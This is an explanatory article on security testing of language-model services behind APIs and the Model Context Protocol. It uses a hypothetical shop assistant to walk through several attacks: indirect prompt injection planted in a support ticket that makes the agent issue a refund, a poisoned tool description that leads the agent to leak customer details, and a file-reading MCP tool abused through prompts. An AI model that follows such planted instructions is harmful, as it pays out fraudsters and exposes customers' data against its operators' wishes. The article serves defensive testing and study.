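# Security testing of language models and agents behind APIs and the Model Context Protocol

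## What is there to test when an API has a language model behind it?

Security testing of AI-backed services means looking, with the owner's permission, for ways to make a service built around a language model leak data, lose money or act against the people who run or use it. Web security testers have for decades sent hostile requests to servers and studied the responses. More recently, researchers have done the same with hostile text and language models. A service that puts a model behind a web address and lets it look things up and change things needs both kinds of testing, and a company's statement that it "had its API tested" could refer to either.

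### APIs, models, agents and tests

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. A phone's weather app, for example, gets its forecast by sending a request to a weather company's API. Each address where an API receives requests is called an endpoint, and a large API can have hundreds, with separate endpoints for logging in, placing an order and cancelling it.

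A language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot do anything else by itself, such as open a database or move money, so developers give it tools. A tool is a function, such as one that refunds an order, that is described to the model in ordinary language. The model requests a tool by writing its name and the values to use. An ordinary program around the model then runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. An agent is a language model run in this loop, choosing and calling tools until the task is done.

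Language models are awkward to test for two reasons. First, their output varies, so the same question can produce different wording from one run to the next, and sometimes a different choice of tool. Second, everything a model works from reaches it as text, including the developer's instructions, the customer's message, the tool descriptions and the contents of any document it looks up. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study based on test requests sent to live servers on the public internet, traces several classes of flaw to this second property, because an agent treats tool descriptions and retrieved data as trusted context when it decides what to do next.

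A penetration test is an authorised attempt by people, usually with the help of software, to break into a system and report how they did it. A written agreement called the scope sets which parts of the system the testers may attack, by which methods and from which accounts. The scope protects the testers, since the same acts without permission are a crime in many countries. It also limits what they can find, because they don't examine parts outside it. The work can include static testing, which means reading code or descriptions without running them, and dynamic testing, which means sending requests to the running system and observing the responses.

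### How the Model Context Protocol works

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024. With MCP, a developer can write the code that connects a database or payment service once for all compatible applications, instead of separately for each one. By July 2026, programmers and their automated systems were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of its latest version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

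Versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are named after their release dates. The current version is 2026-07-28, and the project's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the maintainers' target for the next one.

MCP divides the work among three programs. The host is the AI application, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool. The MCP server is the program that offers tools and data. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) explains that the client is a connector inside the host, and that the host creates one client for each server it uses. The language model is separate from all three and often runs on another company's computers. It never contacts an MCP server directly. The host sends the model text, gets text back and acts on it.

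A server can be local or remote. The host starts a local server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through the process's standard input and output, a transport known as stdio. Padilla points out that a local server runs with the user's identity and files, and that remote networks cannot reach it. According to the *Streamable HTTP* (2026) page of the Model Context Protocol specification, a remote server has a single web address, and the client sends every message there as a separate web request. A remote MCP server is therefore an API with one endpoint, however many tools it offers.

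Before July 2026, every connection began with a handshake. The client sent an `initialize` message with its protocol version and supported features, the server replied with its own, and this exchange determined which features they could use for the rest of the session. The July version removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so a client can call a tool in its first request. It can also send an optional `server/discover` request beforehand to learn what the server supports. Many older servers remain, so a tester has to find out which version a server uses.

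To find out which tools a server offers, the client sends it a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, description and schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts, and the host adds these to the model's input. When the model selects a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the chosen values, and the server runs the function and returns the result. If the call fails because of something the model might be able to fix, such as a date in the wrong format, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page recommends that the client give the model the error text so that the model can try again. A server can therefore put text into the model's input through descriptions, results and errors.

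The list of tools can change over time and differ between callers according to their permissions, but leaving a tool off the list does not disable it. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, training material from the company that sells the Burp Suite testing software, describes a typical flaw in which a server hides a tool from some users but still runs it when they call it by name.

Besides tools, servers can offer resources and prompts. Resources are pieces of data, such as files or database schemas, each with its own address. Prompts are templates for instructions to the model. The Model Context Protocol (2026) overview of server features distinguishes the three by who controls them: the user picks prompts, the application selects which resources to attach, and the model chooses tools. Tools are the first priority for a tester because they can run without a person being involved.

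Sampling works in the opposite direction. A server in the middle of a job can request text from the host's model, so the server's developers don't have to pay for their own. The July version deprecated sampling, so new software should not adopt it. However, it will keep working for at least a year, and tests of existing hosts still have to account for it.

### Who may call a server

Standards documents use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations that developers may set aside for good reason. This distinction matters for the Model Context Protocol, whose *Authorization* (2026) page makes authorisation optional, as did the previous version (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

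If a remote server supports authorisation, it should follow OAuth 2.1, a draft standard from the same family as the one behind the "sign in with" buttons on many websites. When a client sends a request without a token, a string of characters that represents a permission, the server refuses the request and directs the client to the service that issues tokens. The user logs in there and approves access, and the client receives a token that it attaches to every later request. The MCP server must check that the token was issued for that particular server and refuse any other. Local servers skip this procedure and take their credentials from the machine they run on.

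However, the specification's page on remote connections recommends authentication for all of them, and its page on tools says every server "must" have "proper access controls". A remote server with no login can comply with the authorisation page and still break the rule about tools, depending on what counts as proper. A tool that moves money plainly needs a login, while a weather lookup hardly does, and a Model Context Protocol guide strongly recommends authorisation wherever a server handles a user's own data. Because the wording is open to argument, a tester's finding of "no authentication, contrary to the standard" is easier to dispute than a demonstration of what a stranger could do with the tools.

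### A shop's support assistant

Imagine an online shop for kitchen goods. Its website has a chat box, which sends whatever customers type to one public endpoint, `/chat`. Behind that endpoint the shop runs a host application, which uses a language model rented from an AI company and an MCP server written by the shop's own developers. The server offers three tools:

- `read_order` takes an order number and returns the order.
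- `search_tickets` looks through past support tickets, which anyone can open by filling in a web form.
- `issue_refund` returns money to the card that paid.

The developers put the MCP server on a cloud platform and did not publish its address, since only the assistant was supposed to use it. Some months later, they connected the host to a second MCP server, a courier company's, which offers one tool, `track_parcel`. An employee read the tool's description, found it harmless and approved the tool.

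A customer, Maya, logs in and types that the kettle in order 1042 arrived cracked and she wants her money back. Her browser sends the message to `/chat` along with the cookie that identifies her. The host checks the cookie and assembles the text for the model. In Li and Gao's account of MCP hosts, this text consists of fixed instructions from the developers (the system prompt), the list of tools, and the conversation so far.

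The model first outputs the tool name `read_order` and the number 1042. The client sends these to the shop's MCP server, which queries the order database and returns the details: one kettle, £38, delivered on Monday. The host adds the details to the conversation and calls the model again. The model selects `search_tickets` to find out how staff have handled cracked kettles, and gets back several old tickets in the customers' exact words. On the third call it selects `issue_refund`, and the server instructs the payment company to return £38. On the fourth it writes Maya an apology and says that the money is on its way. The host sends this text back through `/chat`, and Maya's browser displays it.

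A tester who can see only the traffic at `/chat` sees one request and one response. Between them were four calls to the model, three to the MCP server, and three more from that server to the database, the ticket system and the payment company. The tester has to guess at those ten exchanges from the wording of the reply.

Nobody at the shop looked at the refund before it went through. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and the desktop hosts in Li and Gao's study ask the user to confirm each one by default, though they also offer a mode that runs tools automatically. A confirmation box would do little for the shop, because the only person present is the customer, who has no reason to turn down a refund.

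### Five flaws

The shop's assistant works well on an honest day. It also has five flaws.

1. The order tool does not check who owns the order. `read_order` returns whatever order matches the number it receives, so Maya can ask about order 1043 and read a stranger's name and address. The host knew who Maya was and never passed that on. The Agentic AI Foundation, writing about the July version of MCP, gives the same warning about shopping-cart numbers: an identifier in a request is no evidence that the sender may use it, and the server has to check ownership on every call.

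2. Instructions in a ticket can trigger a refund. This is prompt injection: text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the chat, and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads. Here the attacker fills in the web form with a complaint that is really addressed to the assistant. Days later another customer's question brings the ticket up in a search, the model treats the text as an order, and a refund goes to the attacker. The attacker never has to use the chat at all. Researchers had documented prompt injection in tool-using agents before MCP existed, as Padilla notes, and flaws of this sort, which an attacker can exploit only if a language model takes part, go by the name of LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities.

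3. The model's reply appears on the page as unfiltered HTML. HTML is the code of which web pages consist. The chat page inserts the reply exactly as it arrives, so if the reply contains code, the customer's browser runs it, with whatever access the customer's login gives. An attacker needs some way of getting code into a reply. A ticket that the model quotes would do.

4. The MCP server answers without a login. Anyone who finds its address can request the list of tools and call `issue_refund` directly, without going near the chat box or the model. As PortSwigger puts it, an MCP server accepts requests from "any client that can send them, not only from AI assistants". Keeping the address quiet is weak protection. Padilla located servers through public records of website certificates, code repositories, package registries and internet-wide scans, and cites one scanning company's figure of more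 than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints.

5. The courier's tool description changes after approval. Tool poisoning means placing hostile instructions in a tool's name or description, which the model reads when it chooses tools. The description of `track_parcel` was harmless when the employee approved it. The courier's server, or someone who has broken into it, later adds a sentence telling the model to include customer details that no parcel search needs. MCP allows this kind of change. The server should notify the client that its list of tools is different, but the notice does not include the new wording, and the client simply fetches the list again.

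The poisoned description can do harm even when Maya has not asked about a parcel, because the host sends the model the full list of tools with every message. A tester who reads only program code will miss it too. Li and Gao stress that tool descriptions are plain text and that static analysis of code does not examine them.

Fixing one flaw can leave a related one open. If the shop puts a login on its MCP server, strangers are shut out, but the ticket can still trigger a refund because that request comes from the shop's own host with a valid token. The login confirms that the assistant made the call but doesn't check whose instructions led to it.

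### Four meanings of "coverage"

Coverage is the share of a stated set that a test exercised. For a service like the shop's, that set can be any of four things, and the four percentages are largely unrelated.

Endpoint coverage is the share of addresses that received at least one request, and the shop has one public endpoint. Tool coverage is the share of the model's four tools that the testers caused to run. Risk-class coverage is the share of flaw types on a list, such as the five above, that the testers tried to find. Behaviour coverage is the share of rules about what the model should or should not do that the testers checked. The shop's developers might have written twelve such rules, including that the assistant never refunds more than the customer paid and never acts on instructions inside a ticket.

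Three tests of the shop, each of which a supplier could fairly describe as thorough, would come out like this:

| Test | Public endpoints | Tools | Risk classes | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scanner sends 5,000 malformed requests to `/chat`, and the host rejects them all before it calls the model | 1 of 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 12 |
| A tester without a login calls the tools on the shop's MCP server, using other customers' order numbers | 0 of 1 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 12 |
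| A tester gives the model twelve prepared conversations with made-up tool results, one for each rule | 0 of 1 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 12 of 12 |

The scanner covers every endpoint but finds none of the five flaws. The tester who tests the MCP server directly finds the missing login and the missing ownership check, but learns nothing about how the model treats a hostile ticket. The twelve conversations show how the model treats one, but no tool ran, so they don't show whether the real refund tool would have paid out.

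Each figure also depends on who drew up the set. The scanner's "1 of 1" becomes "1 of 2" once someone counts the address of the shop's MCP server, which the shop never listed. A single `tools/list` request to that address would count as full endpoint coverage, even though it calls none of the tools behind it. Tool coverage can be just as superficial. A tester who looks up only their own order has covered `read_order` but can't discover that it also returns other people's orders.

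Publication makes a list of risk classes look like a more reliable measure of test coverage than it is. Padilla's testing program, Corvus, has 34 test modules that together address all ten categories in a list of MCP security risks, but the attacker in Padilla's study sends requests directly to MCP servers. A server could pass every module and still give an assistant like the shop's a ticket containing instructions that the model follows. Whether the model follows them depends on the model, the host's instructions and the other text in its context at the time.

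Behaviour coverage is the hardest of the four to measure. An API's endpoints and a server's tools can be listed, but nobody can list everything a customer might type or a ticket might contain, so "12 of 12" counts only the rules that the developers thought of. Passing a test once also doesn't show that the model will always follow the rule, because a model that ignores the hostile ticket on the first attempt may act on the same ticket on the fifth.

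## Which vulnerabilities need the model, and which are ordinary software flaws?

One way to sort the flaws in an AI product is to imagine it without its language model. A flaw is an ordinary software flaw if an attacker's short script could do the same damage by sending the tool the values the model would send, and an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability if the attack fails without a model.

Researchers who compiled a dataset of these vulnerabilities in 2026 identify three ways the model can take part in an attack. The model may write code that the product runs. It may produce some other output, such as a tool request or part of a web page, that the product handles unsafely. Or it may use one of its tools on the attacker's behalf. The researchers call the remaining flaws in AI software "LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities."

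### Three flaws that need a model and one that doesn't

LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, had a component called LLMMathChain that answered maths questions by asking the model to write a short Python program and then running it. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), a numbered public record of this vulnerability, reports that an attacker could use prompt injection to make LangChain run any code. The part that ran the program worked as its developers intended, but they had trusted the model to write only arithmetic.

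A flaw in vLLM, software for running models on one's own servers, let a model's output run as code. When a model requests a tool, vLLM converts the text of the request into proper values, so that "1042" becomes a number. For one family of models, Qwen3-Coder, vLLM passed any value of an unknown type to `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, any logged-in user could run code on the server by getting the model to include it in a tool request. The attacker had to go through the model because the conversion code processed only the model's output.

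An attacker could get a model to act for them through an MCP server called mcp-markdownify-server, whose `get-markdown-file` tool could read any file on the machine. OSV's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025) describes an attacker writing a prompt that, once someone's MCP host reads it, lets the attacker read files of their choice.

This case is borderline. The tool should have refused files outside an agreed folder whether or not the request came from a model, and anyone able to call it directly could have read the same files. The attacker needs a model only if the server runs on someone else's computer and can't be reached over the network. Whether the same code has an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability or an ordinary flaw could therefore depend on whether it runs on a laptop or at a public web address.

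Although MCP servers exist to serve language models, attackers can exploit some of their flaws without one. Padilla tested a server that searches a collection of documents and puts the user's search words straight into a database query. When Padilla's testing program sent a search term containing a fragment of database code, the response was far larger than normal, which showed that the database had run the fragment. This is SQL injection, which web developers have had to guard against since the late 1990s.

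### Forty-one cases out of 116

The 2026 dataset draws on 230 software components used in AI products, most of them taken from Huntr, a platform that pays people to report flaws. Five reviewers narrowed 2,888 vulnerability records for these components to 116 relevant cases. Of these, 41 (35%) needed the model and 75 did not. The 41 fall into five categories, including running a database query that the model wrote, actions by an agent, and displaying the model's output on a page. The largest category has 20 cases and the others have 7, 7, 4 and 3.

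The share of vulnerabilities that need a model varies widely between datasets. The same researchers examined an earlier dataset of 1,229 entries and found that only 11 (less than 1%) needed one. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's public security advisories for words connected with language models and found 295 from January 2025 to January 2026. Of these, 35 concerned packages unrelated to language models. Two annotators labelled a random 100 of the rest and marked 18 as involving prompt injection. Some of the other 82 may also need a model, for instance if a program mishandles the model's output.

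These figures don't measure what share of flaws in live AI services need a model, because they all come from published flaws, mostly in downloadable software. A company that fixes a flaw in a service on its own servers may never publish a record of it, because its customers have nothing to update. The *API ThreatStats Report 2026* (2026) from Wallarm, which sells API protection, acknowledges the same gap in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

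Prompt injections are especially likely to go unrecorded. A vulnerability record usually lists a product and the version that fixes the flaw. If a shop's assistant follows instructions in a hostile support ticket, there may be no faulty line of code to fix, and the shop may not notice. Adding the missing prompt injections would raise the share of flaws that need a model. But hosted services must also have many unpublished ordinary flaws, so it's hard to say whether counting everything that's missing would raise or lower that share.

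### Weakness types, severity and repair

Security databases sort flaws by type using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Among the 295 advisories, Shifat and colleagues found 99 CWE types. The most common was code injection, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation, with 22 each. Deserialisation rebuilds program objects from stored or transmitted data, and when it is unsafe, that data can make the program run code. They found no new type of coding weakness specific to language models.

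The cases that need a model also have familiar weakness types. The official record lists LangChain's flaw as injection, and the advisory for vLLM's flaw lists it as unsafe deserialisation. A tester therefore can't tell from the weakness type whether an attack requires a model, and GitHub advisories have no field for this. Shifat and colleagues give the example of a flaw in spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to text-processing software. The advisory correctly labels the flaw as code injection, but the label doesn't show that an attack passes through prompt templates and text that the model generates.

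The 41 vulnerabilities that need a model may well be more severe than other flaws, but the paper on the 116 cases doesn't give a good measure of how much. Its abstract reports "15.5%" more critical vulnerabilities among the 41 than among the 75 LLM-ecosystem ones, and "30.3%" more than in conventional software. The body of the paper gives different gaps, and the abstract doesn't make clear whether its figures are percentage points. If they are, 15.5 points is about six of the 41 cases, and groups of this size would show a gap that wide by chance 5% to 10% of the time even if the two kinds of flaw were equally severe.

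A severity score assigned to an application doesn't reflect how much the difficulty of an attack depends on the model. LangChain's flaw has a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and vLLM's has 8.8, and both ratings treat the attack as low in complexity, although the attacker must first get a model to comply. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a test application in which a model could make web requests from the server, and tried five attack scenarios on seven models. The models differed substantially in how often they complied, even though the insecure application stayed the same.

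Flaws that need the model are also harder for automated tools to repair. When 20 combinations of coding agent and language model tried to fix the 116 cases, their average success rate was 10.8% lower for these flaws than for ordinary software flaws.

One agent tried to fix a component of LlamaIndex, another library for building on language models, in which an attacker could prompt the model to write a harmful database query. The agent's patch wrapped the query in a standard library function but still ran whatever the model had written. Another agent worked on Vanna, a library that has a model write code for drawing charts, and restricted that code so tightly that ordinary charts stopped working. The standard repair for SQL injection is to send the user's input to the database separately from the query. That repair doesn't work when the product's purpose is to run a query or program that the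 model writes.

### Sorting the shop's flaws

Two of the flaws in the kitchen shop's support assistant clearly need the model under this definition, one is clearly an ordinary software flaw, and two take some argument to classify.

| Flaw | Does an attack need the model? | Where a repair would go |
|---|---|---|
| `read_order` doesn't check who owns the order | Not while strangers can call the MCP server; yes once it has a login | The order tool |
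| Instructions in a ticket trigger a refund | Yes | The host, and limits on refunds |
| The reply appears as unfiltered HTML | Yes, if only the model's replies pass through that code | The chat page |
| The MCP server has no login | No | The MCP server |
| The courier's tool description changes after approval | Yes | The host, which could hold changed descriptions for review |

The missing ownership check changes category when the shop fixes a different flaw. At present, a stranger can call `read_order` directly with the number 1043. Once the MCP server requires a login, a customer can reach the tool only through the assistant, so the attack needs the model even though the order tool hasn't changed. A tester could therefore correctly record the missing check as an ordinary flaw before the login requirement and as an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability after it.

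The unfiltered HTML is a familiar mistake called cross-site scripting. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case in the chat interface of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The attacker disguised code with a simple encoding and asked the model to decode it. The page then ran the decoded code, which could read the user's login token. The 2026 dataset's definition counts this as needing the model, because the dangerous text came from the model's reply. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian would put the underlying flaw in the page. The shop can fix it there, whichever model it rents, by displaying replies as plain text.

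They also construct an attack that needs a model only in its second stage. First, a hostile website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that stores false information in an AI agent's memory. This is an ordinary cross-site request forgery, which works without a model reading anything. Further harm follows when the agent later retrieves the false information and acts on it. A tester who tries only the request would find an unauthorised change to a database and might rate it as minor.

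### Is AI security API security?

Wallarm argues that "AI security is API security" on the grounds that AI adds no entirely new class of vulnerability, the flaws in MCP are API flaws underneath, and attackers are reusing methods that already work against APIs. It also reports that 36% of published AI vulnerabilities involve an API. Padilla and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), which lists 38 MCP threats, reply in effect that text read by a model gives attackers a way in that has no counterpart in older software.

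Wallarm's premise about new classes holds up well for coding mistakes. The 41 cases and the GitHub advisories both consist largely of known weaknesses, which attackers sometimes reach through a model. But people who file vulnerability records have to choose from a catalogue of known weaknesses, so surveying those records is a poor way to discover an unknown one. The records would look much the same if only the attackers' route to old mistakes were new, which is close to what Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude. In their account, the model usually creates no flaw of its own but passes the attacker's influence to a component that trusts it too much.

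The evidence on MCP partly supports Wallarm, and some of it comes from the opposing side. Padilla writes that MCP's new attack surfaces are native to its design, but classes only two of the study's ten categories as unique because they work through natural language: tool poisoning and prompt injection through tool output. Padilla lists weak access control, missing authentication and exhausted resources as well-understood web failures. Another attack alters the "next page" marker in a list to reach files outside the permitted folder, and Padilla counts this as new too. The marker is specific to MCP, but gaining access to files this way is an old technique that needs no model.

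Shen and colleagues also group the two kinds of vulnerability together. They cite two incidents as evidence of what they call a semantic attack surface, meaning all the text the model reads. In the first, a developer's assistant read a malicious file in a public code repository, followed its instructions and leaked data from private repositories. That attack needs a model. The second is a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects to MCP servers. A hostile server could run commands on the user's computer by supplying a malformed web address during login. The program handles the address itself, so the model plays no part. Their list of 38 threats also includes traditional web flaws.

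The 116 cases provide little evidence of what attackers do in practice, because a published vulnerability shows only that an attack is possible. Of these cases, 75 would work without a model and 41 would not. The 75 fit Wallarm's picture of attackers using familiar methods.

Wallarm also cites real breaches as evidence, but how it classifies them can decide in advance whether they count as ordinary software flaws. Its list of the top ten API breaches of 2025 has an entry for Anthropic's Claude APIs, which it attributes to weak access control, though the headline of the news story it cites for that entry includes the words "Prompt Injection Variant".

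The 36% overlap doesn't establish the slogan either, because by Wallarm's own count the other 64% of AI vulnerabilities don't involve an API. Its closeness to the 35% of cases that need a model is a coincidence, as the two figures measure different things in different collections. Wallarm's report also shifts between two conclusions. The first is that "if you cannot secure your APIs, you cannot secure your AI", which the 75 cases support and which neither Padilla nor Shen and colleagues give any reason to deny. The second is that AI security and API security are the same, which would be true only if securing the API were enough to secure the AI.

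Whether fixing every ordinary flaw is enough depends on what the model can still do with hostile text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian retell an experiment in which a visitor to a website asks a chatbot, in plain English, for the whole table of users. The model translates the request into a database query, and the database returns the table. A filter that checks the visitor's message for database code finds none. Still, an ordinary repair would prevent the leak by restricting the chatbot's database account, which had permission to read every table.

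The hostile support ticket has no such repair, because `issue_refund` has to be able to pay refunds. Suppose the shop adds the login and makes its tools check that each order belongs to the logged-in customer. An attacker can still buy a kettle, open a ticket that tells the assistant to refund whoever asks about it, and then ask about the ticket. The request that reaches the MCP server has a valid token, a real order belonging to that customer and the correct price of £38. It looks the same as the request that refunded Maya for her cracked kettle, so a test that examines only API requests cannot tell them apart.

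## What does an ordinary API security test catch, and what does it miss?

Testing API requests alone won't expose the refund fraud, but it can find other flaws in the shop's assistant. The flaws it finds depend on how the testers generate requests and judge responses.

### How an API test works

An automated test usually starts from a machine-readable description of the API, often in the OpenAPI format. The description lists the API's paths (such as `/orders`), the methods each path accepts, the parameters to fill in and the possible responses. A method is the type of action requested, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit data. Each combination of a path and a method is an operation, so GET `/orders` and POST `/orders` are two operations.

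A dynamic scanner is a program that looks for security flaws by sending requests to a running system. It builds requests for each operation, some with ordinary values and others with malformed or hostile ones, such as a fragment of database code where a name belongs.

The program then has to judge the responses by signs it can check automatically. Each response has a three-digit status code. Codes in the 200s mean success, those in the 400s mean the client made a mistake, and those in the 500s mean the server failed. No input should make a server fail, so a 500 code is a convenient sign of a bug. According to *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022), many studies of testing tools report the number of 500 codes as the number of bugs found. Scanners also check for signs such as a database error message, or code they sent appearing unaltered in a web page. *Case-Level Verification in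 Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports that scanners have high recall but produce many false positives, which makes sorting the findings by hand the most expensive step in handling them.

None of these signs reveals a missing ownership check, which testers call broken object-level authorisation, because a response containing someone else's order looks normal. *AuthProbe* (2026), which presents a tool for finding this flaw in recruitment software, explains that a test needs more than one account and a record of which account owns each item. The tester fetches an order as its owner, then repeats the request with another customer's login. If the second request also returns the order, the check is missing. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) adds checks with different users and roles to EvoMaster, a program that generates API tests.

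Both of the shop's access-control flaws are common. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, has ranked broken object-level authorisation first on its API risk list since the first edition in 2019. The EvoMaster researchers cite a review by the API security company 42Crunch of 200 real-world API vulnerabilities and exploits, in which missing authentication was the most frequent flaw in 2025.

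### What API coverage figures count

Suppose the shop's description of `/chat` lists one operation, one parameter (the customer's message) and three responses: 200 for a reply, 400 for a malformed request and 401 for a customer who hasn't logged in. A tester sends "hello" as a logged-in customer, then a malformed request, then "hello" without logging in. The measures below follow *Restats* (2021), which presents a program for calculating API coverage, and *Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs* (2021).

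| Measure | What it counts | The shop's result |
|---|---|---|
| Path coverage | Paths that received a request | 1 of 1 |
| Operation coverage | Operations that received a request | 1 of 1 |
| Parameter coverage | Documented parameters that the requests used | 1 of 1 |
| Parameter value coverage | Possible values tried, for parameters with a fixed set of values | Not applicable |
| Status code coverage | Documented status codes that the server returned | 3 of 3 |

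The tester has scored 100% on every measure that applies, but the model has received one word of input and called no tools. *Restats* also ranks test suites by level, and these three requests meet its fifth-level requirement, which is to trigger every documented status code.

Parameter value coverage would be the most relevant measure for a chat box, but it works only for parameters such as yes/no settings or choices from a list, not for free text.

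Definitions of endpoint coverage also differ between studies. *Testing RESTful APIs* (2022), a survey of the field, mentions one study in which an endpoint counts as covered only if the tests reach all of its operations. Under the looser definition, one request to the endpoint is enough.

When *REST API Testing in DevOps* (2024) compared testing tools on a healthcare application, all of them covered nearly 100% of paths, operations and parameters. They couldn't trigger every documented status code, mainly because they often generated invalid inputs and so received more client errors than successes. The shop's chat box, by contrast, returns a 200 for almost any text in the right format, so a tool can easily produce successful requests that test nothing of interest.

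### Three tests of the support assistant

The example shop orders three tests. The static analysis covers the code of its host, MCP server and chat page. The dynamic scanner is given the description of `/chat` and one customer login. For the manual API test, a person is given two customer accounts and software for editing requests. Because the shop is imaginary, the table shows the results one would expect from how each test works.

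| Flaw | Static analysis | Dynamic scanner | Manual API test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` doesn't check who owns the order | Unlikely: general rules don't define who may see which order | No: it has one account and no order number to replace | Likely: the tester asks for the other account's order |
| Instructions in a ticket trigger a refund | No: there may be no faulty line of code | No: it sends nothing through the ticket form | Unlikely: the tester would have to plant a ticket and watch for refunds |
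| The reply appears as unfiltered HTML | Likely: this is a familiar coding mistake | Only if the model repeats the scanner's code | Likely: the tester asks the model to repeat some harmless HTML |
| The MCP server has no login | Unlikely: the flaw is a missing check | No: the server's address isn't in the description | Yes, if the scope includes the server |
| The courier's tool description changes after approval | No: the description isn't in the shop's code | No: `/chat` doesn't show tool descriptions | No: the shop can't authorise an attack on the courier's server |

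The expected results for static analysis match the limits that *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes. Some tools, such as Semgrep, compare code with patterns. Others, such as CodeQL, can also trace data from a source that an attacker controls to a dangerous operation. Pattern rules can't detect missing authorisation checks, flaws in business logic or flaws that appear only when the program runs. The shop could narrow this gap with its own rule, such as one that flags any tool that doesn't call the shop's ownership check.

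An ordinary test is less certain to catch the unfiltered HTML than "likely" suggests. A rule that flags every insertion of raw HTML would catch it, but a tool that reports only complete routes from an untrusted source might not, because Semgrep, CodeQL and the Python scanner Bandit don't treat a language model's output as such a source (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026, *Agent Audit*).

Better tools of the same kind wouldn't find all five flaws. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, divide security testing into static analysis, dynamic analysis, penetration testing and AI red-teaming, which means attacking the model inside a product. They assign each flaw to the method that can discover it. If ν is the share of flaws that belong to a method, and a test uses only the methods in a set S, then leaving aside lucky finds:

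$$\text{recall} \le \sum_{c \in S} \nu_c$$

The shop's three tests can be expected to find at most three of the five flaws, so their combined recall cannot exceed 60%, however skilled the testers are. The formula simplifies real testing by assigning each flaw to a single method, when methods can overlap. Static analysis and a manual tester might both find the unfiltered HTML, for example, and counting it twice would set the limit too high.

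### Why flaws in the model's behaviour get through

An API test normally puts hostile input in a request and looks for the effect in the response. In the refund attack, the hostile input is in a support ticket, so a scanner could send thousands of ordinary questions and find nothing unless someone had planted the ticket first.

Testing only the chat box can also make a defence look better than it is. In their test application, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian gave the model a list of permitted web addresses and told it to refuse others. This stopped every direct attack, but some attacks still worked when the attacker's instructions arrived in data that a tool returned.

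Even a program designed for testing agents can miss flaws if it delivers its input by the wrong route. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) reports running AgentFuzz, which searches for flaws by generating prompts, on four agents that load "skills", packages of instructions that a user installs. AgentFuzz found none of the 20 flaws that the researchers had confirmed in those agents. The researchers reproduced substantially more flaws when they delivered attacks through an installed skill than when they used direct prompts. The comparison puts AgentFuzz at a disadvantage because its original test applications did not support skills, but a team that tests its agent only through the chat box also leaves attacks through skills untested.

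The model also accepts any sentence as valid input, so no sentence produces the kind of error that a scanner can detect when a stray quotation mark breaks a database query. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats prompt injection as a modern form of older injection attacks. The comparison explains the mechanism well, since in both cases a program handles an attacker's data as instructions, but it helps less with designing a test. Database code has a fixed grammar, so a scanner can work through a list of fragments likely to break a query. An instruction to pay a refund can be worded in any number of ways, in any language, and a model that ignores one wording may follow another.

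A harmful reply can look like a normal success. The shop's host returns status code 200 whether the assistant refunds a cracked kettle, pays a fraudster or reveals a stranger's address, so a program that counts 500 errors records no problem in any of these cases. To recognise the fraud, the tester needs a rule about which refunds the assistant should pay. The tester also needs access to the payment records, because the reply may be wrong about what happened.

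The same request can also produce different responses, which makes the two-account test less reliable when a program compares them. Two customers who ask the assistant the same question may get different replies even when neither reply contains anything private. A scanner that repeats an attack to confirm it can discard a real finding because the model happened to refuse the second time.

Finally, the damage may appear several tool calls later. In the refund attack, `search_tickets` brings in the hostile text and `issue_refund` does the harm, and neither call looks wrong by itself. *AgentLens* (2026) compares AgentFuzz, which focuses on flaws that a single prompt can trigger, with the paper's own tool, also called AgentLens, which uses a graph of the agent to guide the audit. In Langflow, a program for building agents, AgentFuzz found 3 confirmed flaws and AgentLens found 11. In the coding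 assistant Aider, the figures were 0 and 8, and none of AgentFuzz's 30 test messages reached a dangerous operation. These results show that single prompts miss many flaws, but they don't give either tool's recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the two programs contain.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes ChainFuzzer, which also targets this gap. It finds and reproduces flaws in agents that use several tools in sequence.

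### Four OWASP lists

Testing companies often describe their work using OWASP's "Top 10" lists, four of which apply to the shop's assistant. The API list dates from 2023. OWASP (2026) published the current list for language-model applications on 3 August 2026, replacing the 2025 edition. The agent list is the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025. The MCP list is still in beta testing, and its ten entries carry the year 2025.

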